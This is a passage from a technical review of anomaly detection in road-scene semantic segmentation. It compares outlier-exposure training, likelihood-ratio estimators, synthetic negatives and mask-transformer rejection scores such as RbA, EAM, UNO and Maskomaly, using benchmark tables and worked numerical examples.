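| Full method, 1,000 prototypes per class | 94.8 |
| Full method, without enlarging the feature maps | 92.1 |

Going from one mean per class to 200 prototypes adds six points, and the next 800 add less than one. Enlarging the feature maps before scoring adds almost three points, which fits Galesso and colleagues' diagnosis that coarse patches hurt performance on small objects. Distance alone (second row) scores almost 14 points below the full method, and even a single mean per class does better than that once PixOOD combines it with the logits. PixOOD's strong results therefore come from combining a density score with a trained classifier, whereas DNP with ViT-S needs little beyond the distance.

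PixOOD's 94.8 also depends on using only the scores for road and sidewalk, so it flags anything that resembles neither, including an ordinary car. With the unified model, which treats all 19 classes as familiar, mean AP on the road area is 87.1.

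## The case for training on pasted objects

Supporters of outlier exposure agree that no training set can contain every kind of anomaly, but they say it doesn't have to. Ordinary training never penalises confidence itself, and training on negatives adds that penalty. If the network learns from the negatives that some objects should not get a confident label, it should also become less confident about objects unlike any of them.

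Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made this argument for image classifiers. They wrote that it is difficult to model the full distribution of inliers, but that a network exposed to outliers can learn effective cues for whether an input is unfamiliar. Their training objective adds one term to the usual one:

E_in[L(f(x), y)] + λ E_neg[L_OE(f(x′))],

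where L is the ordinary classification loss, x′ is a negative, and L_OE is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. They kept the negatives separate from the test outliers and did not tune the method to each test set. Averaged over many kinds of outlier, the FPR95 of maximum softmax fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a classifier of CIFAR-10 images and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a classifier of places. A classifier of house numbers, with natural photographs as its negatives, could also detect emojis, which look nothing like natural photographs.

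For road scenes, Shoeb and colleagues took the DINOv2-based network from their comparison of simple scores and fine-tuned it on COCO negatives. This raised the AP of entropy from 42.7 to 81.5 on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9 to 85.4 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The backbone and the score stayed the same, so the gain came from the training.

They still have doubts about training on pasted objects. It might teach a network a broad notion of "objectness", but the network could also overfit to the objects in its training set. They also ask whether outliers are still out of distribution once a model has trained on them.

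### How to make a mixed-content image

Most methods use some version of the same recipe:

1. Choose a source of negatives, usually COCO or ADE20K, a labelled photo collection that covers more classes than COCO.
2. Drop the images that contain inlier classes, such as people and cars.
3. Cut out an object along its labelled outline.
4. Resize it at random and paste it at a random position in a Cityscapes image.
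5. Fine-tune a segmenter that has already trained on Cityscapes, with one loss for the pasted pixels and another for the rest.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, write the pasting step as

x = (1 − m) ⊙ x_in + m ⊙ x_out
y = (1 − m) ⊙ y_in + m ⊙ y_out,

where m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every pixel therefore comes entirely from one of the two images. The second line does the same for the labels, with an extra label for the negative. There is no rule about what the object may cover, so a pasted cow can end up on a roof or in front of a pedestrian, in which case it also replaces the pedestrian's label.

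*RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a rejection score for mask transformers, reports that step 2 leaves about 40,000 COCO images. It used only 300 COCO images, chosen once, and pasted objects from them into each training image with a probability of 10%. Fine-tuning took 2,000 steps of 16 images, so the network trained on only about 3,200 mixed-content images. AP on RoadAnomaly still rose from 78.5 to 85.4. This supports the claim that negatives don't need to cover every anomaly, since 300 photographs cover very little of what could end up on a road.

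The negatives don't have to be free of inliers either. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, took theirs from ImageNet, a large image classification dataset that includes cabs and streetcars and has buildings in many backgrounds. They filled about half of each training batch with street scenes, so correctly labeled inlier pixels vastly outnumbered those mislabeled as negatives.

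### What each loss changes

Bevandić and colleagues also compared four ways of adding outlier detection to a segmenter. They trained on Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset, and pasted ImageNet content into the street images at 5% of their size. For testing, they pasted animals from Pascal VOC into images from WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes.

| Output of the network | Trained on negatives | AP, pasted animals | Inlier mIoU |
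|---|---|---|---|
| 19 classes | No | 6.0 | 49.1 |
| 19 classes and an outlier class | Yes | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| 19 classes, equal probabilities on negatives | Yes | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| 19 classes and a separate outlier head | Yes | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| 19 independent yes-or-no outputs | Yes | 57.3 | 42.7 |

All four designs detect far more outliers than the network trained without negatives, though the test objects were also pasted, which may favour these designs. All four also lose some inlier accuracy. An extra outlier class shares a softmax with the inlier classes, so noisy negatives affect the weights that separate road from pavement. Training for equal probabilities causes false alarms at the borders between classes, where the highest probability is already low. The separate head avoids both problems. It predicts the probability of an outlier from the same features as the classification head, which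 trains only on inliers. It loses the least mIoU of the four, but still loses some because the negatives change the features that both heads share.

**Maximised entropy** uses the equal-probabilities idea with whole COCO photographs instead of pasted objects. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, give the loss at a negative pixel as

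−(1/19) Σ_c log p_c.

The loss is lowest, at log 19 ≈ 2.94, when all 19 class probabilities are equal. A pixel with a probability of 0.982 for one class and 0.001 for each of the others has a loss of 6.5. The anomaly score is the entropy divided by log 19, so it runs from 0 to 1. Before this kind of training, high entropy often means only that a pixel is ambiguous. Training on pasted objects encourages high entropy for unfamiliar objects too.

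Chan and colleagues conclude that COCO is a better source of negatives than the void regions of Cityscapes. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximised entropy has an AP of 77.9, while the void classifier has 4.8. But the void classifier adds an outlier class instead of maximising entropy, so some of this gap may come from the difference in loss.

Maximised entropy leaves one thing uncontrolled. Adding the same constant to all 19 logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the loss has no effect on the overall size of the logits. Several other methods work on this directly, through the energy

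E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c),

which is the same quantity that cDNP adds to its nearest-neighbour distances. Energy is high when all the logits are low.

**PEBAL** combines energy with an option to abstain. The network gets an extra output with probability p₀, and the loss for a pixel of class y has the form −log(p_y + p₀/a). Abstaining earns partial credit, which shrinks as the penalty a grows. PEBAL computes this penalty separately for each pixel from its energy, so abstaining gives a lower loss where the energy is high than where it is low. A second term pushes the energy of inliers below one margin and the energy of negatives above another. Liu and colleagues object that these two margins are hard to tune, and that training converges poorly on the negatives because inlier pixels are so much more common.

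**Residual Pattern Learning (RPL)** is their alternative. It freezes the entire segmenter and adds a small module, which takes features from the backbone and computes a correction to the features that the final classification layer receives. On negatives the loss is

max(0, −E(x)) = max(0, log Σ_c exp(z_c)),

which has no margins to tune. If all 19 logits are equal, it reaches zero once they are at or below −2.94. On the rest of the image, the module trains to reproduce the original segmenter's labels and entropy, so it learns to leave inliers alone.

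Liu and colleagues also wanted to prevent failures in new surroundings, because PEBAL raised many false alarms when the scene changed from city to countryside. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the feature vectors of two inlier pixels or two negative pixels and pushes apart those of an inlier and a negative. The negatives come from both the mixed-content images and the original COCO photographs, so the module has to recognise the same kind of object in different settings.

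PEBAL and RPL both use DeepLabv3+ and paste COCO objects into Cityscapes images, but RPL with the contrastive loss scores much higher. Its AP is 85.9 on RoadObstacle21, compared with 5.0 for PEBAL, and 83.5 on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 49.1. Pasting objects is therefore not enough on its own to produce a good detector.

**DenseHybrid** trains an outlier head and a density together. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) builds on its loss, which has the form

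−E_in[ln P(y | x) + ln P(d_in | x)] − β E_neg[ln P(d_out | x) − ln p̂(x)].

Here P(d_in | x) and P(d_out | x) are the outlier head's probabilities that a pixel is an inlier or a negative, and p̂(x) is an unnormalised density, the sum of the exponentials of the network's logits. Training improves the class label and raises P(d_in | x) on inliers, while it raises P(d_out | x) and lowers the density on negatives. The anomaly score is the difference in the last bracket, ln P(d_out | x) − ln p̂(x), so a pixel can score high because it resembles the negatives or because it is improbable as an inlier. DenseHybrid has an AP of 87.1% and an FPR95 of 0.2% on RoadObstacle21.

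### Likelihood ratios

Density scoring and outlier exposure meet in the likelihood ratio. If p_in is the feature density of inliers and p_out that of anomalies, a result from statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best possible test flags a feature when

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

exceeds a threshold. No other test catches more anomalies at the same false positive rate. A density score uses only the denominator, so it implicitly treats p_out as uniform.

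That assumption depends on how the network happens to represent the data. Chan and colleagues show this with the formula for a change of variables. If an invertible function turns x into x′, the density becomes

p′(x′) = p(x) · |det(dx/dx′)|.

The last factor can make a rare feature look common. In one dimension, for example, replacing each value with its percentile among inliers makes the inlier density flat, so a typical inlier and an extreme one would get the same density score. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator.

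Nobody knows p_out, so methods use the negatives as a stand-in. They also don't need to model either density. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the standard trick. Train a classifier to tell equal numbers of inliers and negatives apart, and let P be its probability that x is a negative. By Bayes' rule,

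p_out(x) / p_in(x) = P / (1 − P).

An outlier head is therefore already a likelihood ratio estimator. Having fewer negatives than inliers in training only multiplies the ratio by a constant, which changes the threshold but not the ranking.

A one-dimensional example shows what the ratio gains and what it risks. Let inliers follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let negatives follow N(4, 1). The log ratio is

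−(x − 4)²/2 + x²/2 = 4x − 8.

Leaving out a constant, the density score is x²/2.

| Feature x | Density score | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8 | −24 |
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose a test anomaly lies at x = −4. The inlier density there is about 3,000 times lower than at the mean, so the density score is high. But the log ratio is −24, compared with −8 at the inlier mean, so the anomaly looks more normal than the most typical inlier. This happens because the classifier was trained with anomalies on the right, and no point in the table is farther from them than −4.

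With thresholds that flag 5% of inliers, the ratio detects 99.1% of anomalies drawn from N(4, 1), and the density score detects 97.9%. If the anomalies come from N(−4, 1), the density score still detects 97.9%, but the ratio detects almost none. In one dimension, the ratio's small gain on the first group seems too little to justify missing the second.

The ratio looks much better than the density score when there are many dimensions. With 1,024 independent dimensions of variance 1, a difference of 4 in just one of them raises the average squared distance from the centre only from 1,024 for inliers to 1,040 for anomalies. At the same false positive rate, the density score catches only about 10% of anomalies, because random variation in the other dimensions hides the difference. The ratio still catches 99.1%, because it uses the negatives to identify which dimension matters.

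More varied negatives reduce the risk. If half of them come from N(−4, 1) and half from N(4, 1), the log ratio at x = −4 rises from −24 to 7.3. Two kinds of negative are enough to surround the inliers in one dimension, but 1,024 dimensions have far too many directions to cover. Outlier exposure therefore depends on unknown objects differing from inliers in mostly the same ways as the negatives do. This is more plausible in the features of a large pretrained network than in raw pixels, because many kinds of object may differ from road in similar ways in those features.

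Adding a density term, as DenseHybrid does, doesn't fully solve the problem. With exact densities and the original negatives, the combined score would be about −15 at x = −4 and −7 at the inlier mean. The density term raises the score above its value at the inlier mean only when x is below −8.

### UEM and the uncertainty-aware ratio

UEM applies the likelihood ratio to road scenes with a separate module, which leaves the segmenter unchanged. Shoeb and colleagues describe two versions. The generative version models inliers and negatives with a variant of GMMSeg and divides the two densities. The discriminative version uses a classifier and does better on RoadObstacle21, with an AP of 94.4 against 88.3 and an FPR95 of 0.1% against 0.4%. This fits the theory, since a classifier only has to learn where the two groups differ, while a generative model has to describe each fully. UEM also worked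 better with features from DINOv2 than with those from Swin, a transformer trained with labels, or CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

A later method, LR, takes its features from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmenter that outlines whatever object a prompt points to. LR has an AP of 83.7 on LostAndFound-NoKnown but an FPR95 of 100%, probably because an object that no prompt points to gets no mask.

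Hölle and colleagues address the problem of features far from all the training data. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on samples from N(−0.4, 1) and N(0.4, 1). Its confidence kept growing with distance from the centre, even where it had almost no training samples. Their alternative is an evidential classifier, which outputs two positive numbers, e_in and e_out, for the amount of evidence on each side. The likelihood ratio becomes

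(1 + e_out) / (1 + e_in).

A typical road pixel with e_in = 99 and almost no evidence for an outlier has a ratio of about 0.01. A feature with almost no evidence on either side has a ratio of about 1. An anomaly at x = −4 in the earlier example could therefore score higher than a typical inlier, if the network outputs little evidence there.

The full method is a small network on top of frozen DINOv2 features. It processes each feature vector separately, so that the surrounding road doesn't influence the score of a small object. Hölle and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, which also trained on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes.

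| Test set | AP, ordinary | AP, evidential | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7 | 80.9 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3 | 93.0 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9 | 95.4 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

AP improves most on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where Hölle and colleagues say the boxes and pallets differ substantially from COCO objects. An estimate based on COCO should be least reliable there, so the result supports their reasoning.

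They also used Fishyscapes Static to check how the ordinary classifier scores real features far from every class mean. It tended to give them a high outlier probability, the opposite of the failure at x = −4. This is reassuring, but the anomalies in that test set are also pasted objects, so the result is weak evidence about anomalies that differ from the negatives.

### NFlowJS: negatives from a generative model

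If anomalies may fall on a side of the inliers that the negatives don't cover, one solution is to generate negatives on all sides. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) do this with NFlowJS in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*. Their second reason for avoiding real negatives is that a method will do unusually well on test anomalies related to its negatives, and competition on popular benchmarks may gradually lead researchers to choose negatives that suit the test objects.

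NFlowJS trains a normalizing flow alongside the segmenter. Embedding Density uses a flow to score features, but here the flow generates small image patches. In each training step:

1. The flow turns random numbers into a patch between 16 and 216 pixels on each side.
2. The patch replaces a random part of a street image.
3. The segmenter trains to label the rest of the image correctly and to give equal class probabilities inside the patch.
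4. The flow trains on two goals. It should give a high likelihood to the piece of street that the patch replaced, and it should generate patches for which the segmenter's class probabilities are nearly equal.

The flow's loss is

−ln p(x_c) + λ Σ JS(U, p),

where x_c is the replaced piece, U gives every class the same probability, p is the segmenter's prediction, and the sum runs over the pixels of the patch. The first term pulls the generated patches towards real street scenes and the second pushes them away. Together they favour patches near the border of the inlier distribution. The results look like abstract versions of road, sky, cars and buildings.

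JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

JS(U, p) = ½ KL(U ‖ M) + ½ KL(p ‖ M), with M = (U + p)/2,

where KL is the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence. Grcić and colleagues chose it because the flow sometimes generates a patch that really does look like road. Suppose the segmenter gives road nearly all the probability and each of the other 18 classes one in a million. KL(U ‖ p) is then 10.1, and with one in a trillion it is 23.2. Penalties that large would teach the segmenter to doubt real road. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.59 in both cases and can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

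The same divergence provides the anomaly score, which is higher when a pixel's class probabilities are closer to equal. NFlowJS divides the logits by 2 before computing the score. This lowers the relative score of pixels whose probability is split mainly between two classes, which reduces false alarms at the borders between classes. The flow is needed only during training, so detection adds 7.8 milliseconds to the 46.5 the segmenter takes on a 2048 by 1024 pixel image.

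On LostAndFound-NoKnown, NFlowJS reaches an AP of 89.3 and an FPR95 of 0.7%. PixOOD has the highest AP in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, at 85.1, but that comparison leaves out NFlowJS. On RoadObstacle21, NFlowJS has an AP of 85.5 and an FPR95 of 0.4%. (Hölle and colleagues list this FPR95 as 50.36% in their results table. That looks like a copying error, because Nayal and colleagues list an FPR95 of 0.4% and a mean F1 of 50.4.) NFlowJS does much worse on RoadAnomaly21, with an AP of 56.9 and an FPR95 of 34.7%.

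NFlowJS's good results on small obstacles show that a method can do well with negatives that contain no recognisable foreign objects. However, its inlier data may explain part of these results. For these tests, NFlowJS trained on 25,231 street images from Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash 2, while many competitors use only the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Training on more varied roads should reduce false alarms regardless of which negatives are used.

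### The cost in inlier accuracy

A common objection to outlier exposure is that it makes the segmenter worse at segmenting inlier classes. Fine-tuning on negatives moves the boundaries between these classes as well as the boundary around them. Liu and colleagues warn that the segmenter can mislabel pixels of less common classes, such as fence or sidewalk, as a common class such as road. Shoeb and colleagues call a loss of accuracy highly undesirable because a car encounters known objects far more often than unknown ones.

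Nayal and colleagues measured the effect on Mask2Former by fine-tuning the same trained network with each method. Its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 82.3 to 75.3 with PEBAL, 80.3 with DenseHybrid and 82.2 with RbA. Because mIoU averages over 19 classes, PEBAL's seven-point loss could mean that every class lost seven points or that the scores of a few rare classes fell almost to zero.

Other measurements are less favourable to RbA. Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points for RbA and 1.6 points for maximised entropy, or about 2 points when they applied it to their DINOv2 network. Chan and colleagues had reported losses of at most 0.3% for maximised entropy on Cityscapes, well below the 1% they considered acceptable. The loss depends on the network, how long it trains and how much weight the negatives get, so these figures don't necessarily contradict each other, but a small loss in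 one set-up doesn't guarantee a small loss in another.

One option is to fine-tune very little of the network. RbA changes only the final layers, which predict masks and classes and hold 0.21% of the parameters. That may explain the small drop its developers measured, though the 2.5 points suggest it isn't always enough. Another is to give the negatives less weight. Grcić and colleagues set the weight of their negative loss to 0.03 because this did not reduce segmentation accuracy.

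A more reliable solution is to freeze the segmenter and train a separate detector. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) did this with SynBoost in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*. SynBoost builds on image resynthesis. A separate network compares the photograph with a redrawn version, using several uncertainty maps as extra input. That network trains on the void regions of Cityscapes and on images redrawn after changing an object's label. Because the segmenter is frozen, its accuracy stays the same. But redrawing is slow. Grcić and colleagues measured an overhead of about 20 times the running time of their own segmenter.

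RPL, UEM and the evidential method avoid the redrawing. RPL can take class labels from the original segmenter and anomaly scores from the corrected features, so the labels don't have to change. False alarms still matter even with an accurate segmenter, because a car that treats a wrongly flagged pixel as unknown loses a correct label.

Like density methods, methods that freeze the backbone also can't separate an anomaly from an inlier with the same features. Fine-tuning the backbone on negatives can make those features differ, which is the strongest reason to accept some loss in inlier accuracy. This may rarely be necessary with a good enough backbone. On frozen DINOv2 features, UEM reaches an AP of 95.6 on RoadAnomaly21 and the evidential method reaches 94.2, while DenseHybrid, which retrains its segmenter, reaches 78.0.

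## The case for mask transformers that reject unclaimed pixels

Density scores and outlier exposure both try to fix a segmenter that has to give every pixel one of 19 labels. Supporters of mask transformers instead replace that segmenter with a network such as Mask2Former, which can classify a region as "no object". If no region of a known class covers a pixel, the network has in effect rejected all 19 classes there, even if it never trained on outlier examples.

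Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, argue that mask-level recognition leaves more room for rejection than a per-pixel softmax, because regions can overlap or leave gaps. They also point out that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a decision about a region can draw on more evidence than a decision about one pixel. Nayal and colleagues add that per-pixel scores give noisy anomaly maps, with false alarms along class borders.

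The network can outline an anomaly such as a cow cleanly in two ways. It can leave the cow uncovered, so that the edges of the road and vegetation regions around it form the outline. It can also cover the cow with a region that supplies the outline, but it must then give that region a low probability for every known class. Some of the methods below rely more on the first way and others more on the second.

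### How Mask2Former labels a pixel

Mask2Former takes an image through four steps:

1. The backbone computes features at several resolutions, and a component called the pixel decoder combines them into a fine grid of feature vectors.
2. A second component, the transformer decoder, starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, usually 100. Each query will produce one region. The decoder updates the queries with information from the image and from each other. In this step a query uses only the pixels inside the region that the previous layer predicted for it, a restriction called masked attention.
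3. For each query n, the network multiplies the query vector with the feature vector at every pixel and applies a sigmoid. The result is a mask M_n, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel.
4. From the same query, a softmax gives probabilities P_n for the 19 classes and a twentieth option, "no object".

The score of class k at pixel x is a sum over all queries:

L_k(x) = Σ_n P_n(k) M_n(x).

A query that gives road a probability of 0.9 and has a mask value of 0.95 at a pixel adds 0.86 to that pixel's road score. A query with a no-object probability of 0.95 adds at most 0.05 in total to the known-class scores, however high its mask value is. The 19 scores need not add up to one. This is not visible in the ordinary segmentation map, because each pixel gets the label with the highest L_k even when all 19 scores are close to zero.

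During training, each class in an image has one target mask containing all of that class's pixels. An algorithm pairs each target with a query to minimize the total error. Each paired query learns to predict its target's mask and class, and the others learn to predict "no object".

This training makes the phrase "without negatives" less clear-cut. Void regions belong to no target mask, and Grcić and colleagues note that the loss penalises masks that include void pixels, whereas an ordinary per-pixel loss skips them. SegmentMeIfYouCan marks the void classifier as "requires OoD data" because it trains on these same Cityscapes void regions. So a Mask2Former trained only on Cityscapes has already learned to leave some unfamiliar content unclaimed, although results tables list it as using no outlier data.

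### RbA: rejected by all

RbA, the score of Nayal and colleagues, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no classifier with probability σ(L_k), where σ is a function that maps L_k to a value between 0 and 1. If the classes exclude each other, the probability that one of them applies is the sum of these values. The probability that none applies is then

1 − Σ_k σ(L_k(x)).

Nayal and colleagues drop the constant 1, which doesn't affect the ranking, and use tanh for σ:

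RbA(x) = −Σ_k tanh(L_k(x)).

Tanh leaves a class score of 0 at 0, so a class without any support adds nothing to the sum, whereas an ordinary sigmoid would turn that score into 0.5. The result isn't a true probability, because three classes with a score of 1 each would sum to 2.3 after tanh, making the probability of "none" negative.

The yes-or-no reading needs some evidence, because the queries influence each other inside the decoder. Nayal and colleagues ran their Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K, another driving dataset, and counted how often each query predicted each class with more than 98% confidence. A single query dominated for every class. They then segmented each Cityscapes class with only its specialised query, removing the other queries before the decoder in one version and after it in another, so that all the queries could still interact. Accuracy hardly changed for most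 classes. It dropped for rare classes such as train, truck and bus, though the drop was slightly smaller when the queries could interact.

The test shows that a specialised query can usually find its class without the others, but not that all the queries give low scores to an unknown object, since accuracy on Cityscapes classes only measures inliers. Nayal and colleagues provide more direct evidence by grouping pixels by their class scores. They found four patterns: one high score on inliers, almost no score on anomalies, two medium scores on borders between classes, and several weak scores in ambiguous background.

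An example with three classes shows why borders matter.

| Pixel | Road | Sidewalk | Car | Maximum logit score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.95 | −0.77 |
| Border of road and sidewalk | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Unclaimed object | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

For the border pixel, tanh(0.50) + tanh(0.45) = 0.46 + 0.42 = 0.88. Maximum logit uses only the larger of the two class scores, so it puts the border about halfway between the road and the object. RbA adds the two scores and ranks the border as even less anomalous than the middle of the road, because tanh flattens out at high values and two medium scores therefore count for more than one high score. But most of the benefit comes from adding the scores, since a plain sum would give −0.98 for the road, −0.95 for the border and −0.10 for the object.

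On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, replacing maximum logit with RbA on Mask2Former cut FPR95 from 22.1% to 10.6% but raised AP only from 58.5 to 61.0. This suggests that RbA mainly removes false alarms.

However, adding up weak scores can make an anomaly that looks a little like several known classes pass as an inlier. Suppose a tractor scores 0.3 each for car, truck and bus. Its anomaly score is −0.30 under maximum logit, which is clearly more anomalous than the border pixel, but −0.87 under RbA, which is practically the same as the border pixel.

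### What fine-tuning adds to RbA

RbA works without negatives, but fine-tuning on the 300 fixed COCO images improves it. On negative pixels, the extra loss is

max(0, α − RbA(x))², with α = 5.

RbA never exceeds 0, so it can't reach the target of 5, and the loss always pushes the class scores on negatives towards zero. Nayal and colleagues also tried mean squared error with the same target and report an AP of 80.7 on RoadAnomaly, compared with 85.4 for their own loss. The two formulas are identical when RbA is at or below 0, so the difference must come from elsewhere in the set-up.

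They also tested how much of the network to change.

| Part fine-tuned | Share of parameters | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation | Inlier mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 82.3 |
| Final mask and class layers | 0.21% | 85.4 | 70.8 | 82.2 |
| Transformer decoder | 1.93% | 85.1 | 72.6 | 80.2 |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 75.8 | 69.8 | 81.6 |
| Whole model | 100% | 76.0 | 73.9 | 80.8 |

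Fine-tuning the whole model gives the best result on Lost and Found but a worse result on RoadAnomaly than no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only 0.21% of the parameters improves both. The original features seem to separate many anomalies already, and training on negatives mostly adjusts the last layers to use that information. Pasting a negative object into 40% of the images instead of 10% leaves AP on RoadAnomaly about the same and reduces mIoU by almost a point.

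Even the version without negatives requires training a modified Mask2Former rather than using an existing one. Nayal and colleagues trained with one transformer decoder layer instead of the usual nine. Extra layers improved the masks and inlier accuracy but worsened class predictions and anomaly detection.

### EAM and UNO: a score for each mask

Grcić and colleagues began with the simplest form of rejection, −max_n M_n, which is high where no mask covers the pixel. It did better than a per-pixel segmenter, but many anomalous pixels lay inside a confident mask. They concluded that the score also has to use uncertainty about each region's class.

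Their method, EAM, scores every region first and then spreads the result over the pixels:

EAM(x) = −Σ_n M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k).

Maximum logit does the same operations in the other order, −max_k Σ_n M_n(x) P_n(k). The two scores differ when two regions share a pixel. At the border in the example, suppose the road mask has a value of 0.50, the sidewalk mask has 0.45, and the network is certain of both classes. EAM gives −0.95, so the border looks as normal as the middle of the road.

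A van that lies fully inside one mask, with a probability of 0.50 for car and 0.45 for truck, has the same class scores as at the border (0.50, 0.45 and 0). RbA therefore gives −0.88 again, but EAM gives −0.50. EAM stays low when it is uncertain where a region ends but rises when it is uncertain what the region is, while RbA stays low in both cases. The higher EAM score is a disadvantage for the van, which is an inlier, but an advantage for the tractor, which gets −0.30 if one mask covers it with 0.3 each for car, truck and bus.

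Fine-tuning EAM requires no new loss or layer. Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into street scenes and label the objects' pixels void. Because no target mask includes a pasted object, the usual loss penalises any query whose mask covers it. An ordinary per-pixel segmenter can't learn from the pasted objects because its loss ignores void pixels.

UNO takes nearly the opposite approach and gives the negatives a class of their own. Each region now has 21 possible labels: the 19 inlier classes, "negative" and "no object". The score is

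UNO(x) = Σ_n M_n(x) · [P_n(negative) − max_k P_n(k)],

where k runs over the inlier classes. Suppose one mask fully covers each of these objects:

| Object | Highest inlier probability | Negative probability | EAM | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| Cow that resembles a person | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Object much like the negatives | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.93 |

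UNO gives a score of about 0 to pixels that no mask covers, so an object that resembles the negatives ranks above one without a mask. UNO is therefore partly a rejection score and partly an outlier head for regions.

The two parts make different mistakes. Inlier uncertainty causes false alarms at borders, and the negative class sometimes flags ordinary objects. On RoadAnomaly, after fine-tuning on ADE20K objects, inlier uncertainty alone has an AP of 66.2, the negative class alone 80.4, and the two together 88.5. With generated patches like those of NFlowJS in place of real objects, the APs are 70.4, 54.2 and 82.4 respectively. The negative class is much weaker there, presumably because real anomalies look little like generated patches, but adding it to inlier uncertainty still raises AP by 12 points. The combination also beat each part alone in a small test with pasted pieces of sea for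 training and chairs for testing.

This fine-tuning is cheap. It took 30 minutes on three GPUs, after 48 hours of ordinary training.

### Mask2Anomaly: attention, contrast and a filter

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, were less impressed with Mask2Former as it stands. They used the score

s(x) = 1 − max_k L_k(x),

which they call maximum softmax, though it ranks pixels exactly as maximum logit does in the examples above. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it reached an AP of only 10.6 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set.

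The Mask2Anomaly paper attributes missed anomalies to masked attention, in which a query uses only the pixels inside its own region and so gets no information about an anomaly outside it. The model therefore adds a second attention step over the pixels outside the region, and each query combines the results of both steps.

The second change is a contrastive loss, which trains on pasted COCO objects. Its stated aim is to separate the scores of inliers and negatives by a margin m, which corresponds to

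½ s² on inliers and ½ max(0, m − s)² on negatives, with m = 0.75.

If a known class claims a negative with a class score of 0.90, then s = 0.10 and the loss is 0.21. The loss reaches zero when s rises to 0.75, so the network doesn't have to reject negatives completely. (The printed formula leaves out the 1 in s. Taken literally, it would reward the network for rejecting inliers, so this is probably a misprint.)

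The third change is a filter that sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts a region of "stuff" other than road. Image researchers often divide a scene into "stuff", such as sky, vegetation and road, and "things", which are countable objects such as cars. Rai and colleagues assume that anomalies are things and that they are often on the road.

Their tests on the same validation set show what each change contributes.

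| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mask2Former | 10.6 | 89.4% |
| New attention | 32.4 | 26.0% |
| New attention and filter | 35.1 | 87.1% |
| New attention and contrastive loss | 69.0 | 24.1% |
| All three | 69.4 | 9.5% |

Outlier fine-tuning raises AP the most but lowers inlier mIoU by 1.6 points. The filter is riskier. It cuts FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5% after fine-tuning but raises it from 26.0% to 87.1% without fine-tuning, likely because stuff regions then still cover more than 5% of the anomalous pixels. The filter sets the scores of those pixels to zero, so catching 95% of anomalous pixels requires a threshold that flags nearly everything. The filter therefore seems safe only if the network has already learned to exclude unknown objects from its stuff regions. It could also suppress detection of a box on the sidewalk or an aeroplane in the sky if the surrounding region included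 it.

### Maskomaly: masks chosen on labelled anomalies

*Maskomaly* (Ackermann, Sakaridis and Yu, 2023) uses an ordinary Mask2Former without retraining it. Some of the network's queries regularly produce masks around anomalies, but the network discards these masks as "no object". The method combines a map built from these masks with a map of rejected pixels.

The rejection map starts from the known-class regions. At each pixel, it takes the smallest value of

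1 − M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k)

over those regions, so one confident region is enough to clear the pixel. If two known-class masks both exceed 0.1 at a pixel, Maskomaly treats it as a border and sets its score to almost zero. The second map takes the largest value of M_n(x) · P_n(no object) over the selected anomaly masks. The final score is 0.6 times the first map plus 0.4 times the second.

Suppose the model assigns a cow to the person class with a confidence of 0.90, and an anomaly mask also covers the cow with a value of 0.90. Rejection alone gives a score of 0.10. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.42, compared with 0.03 for the middle of the road in the first example. The anomaly mask can therefore raise the score of an object that the model has mistaken for a known class.

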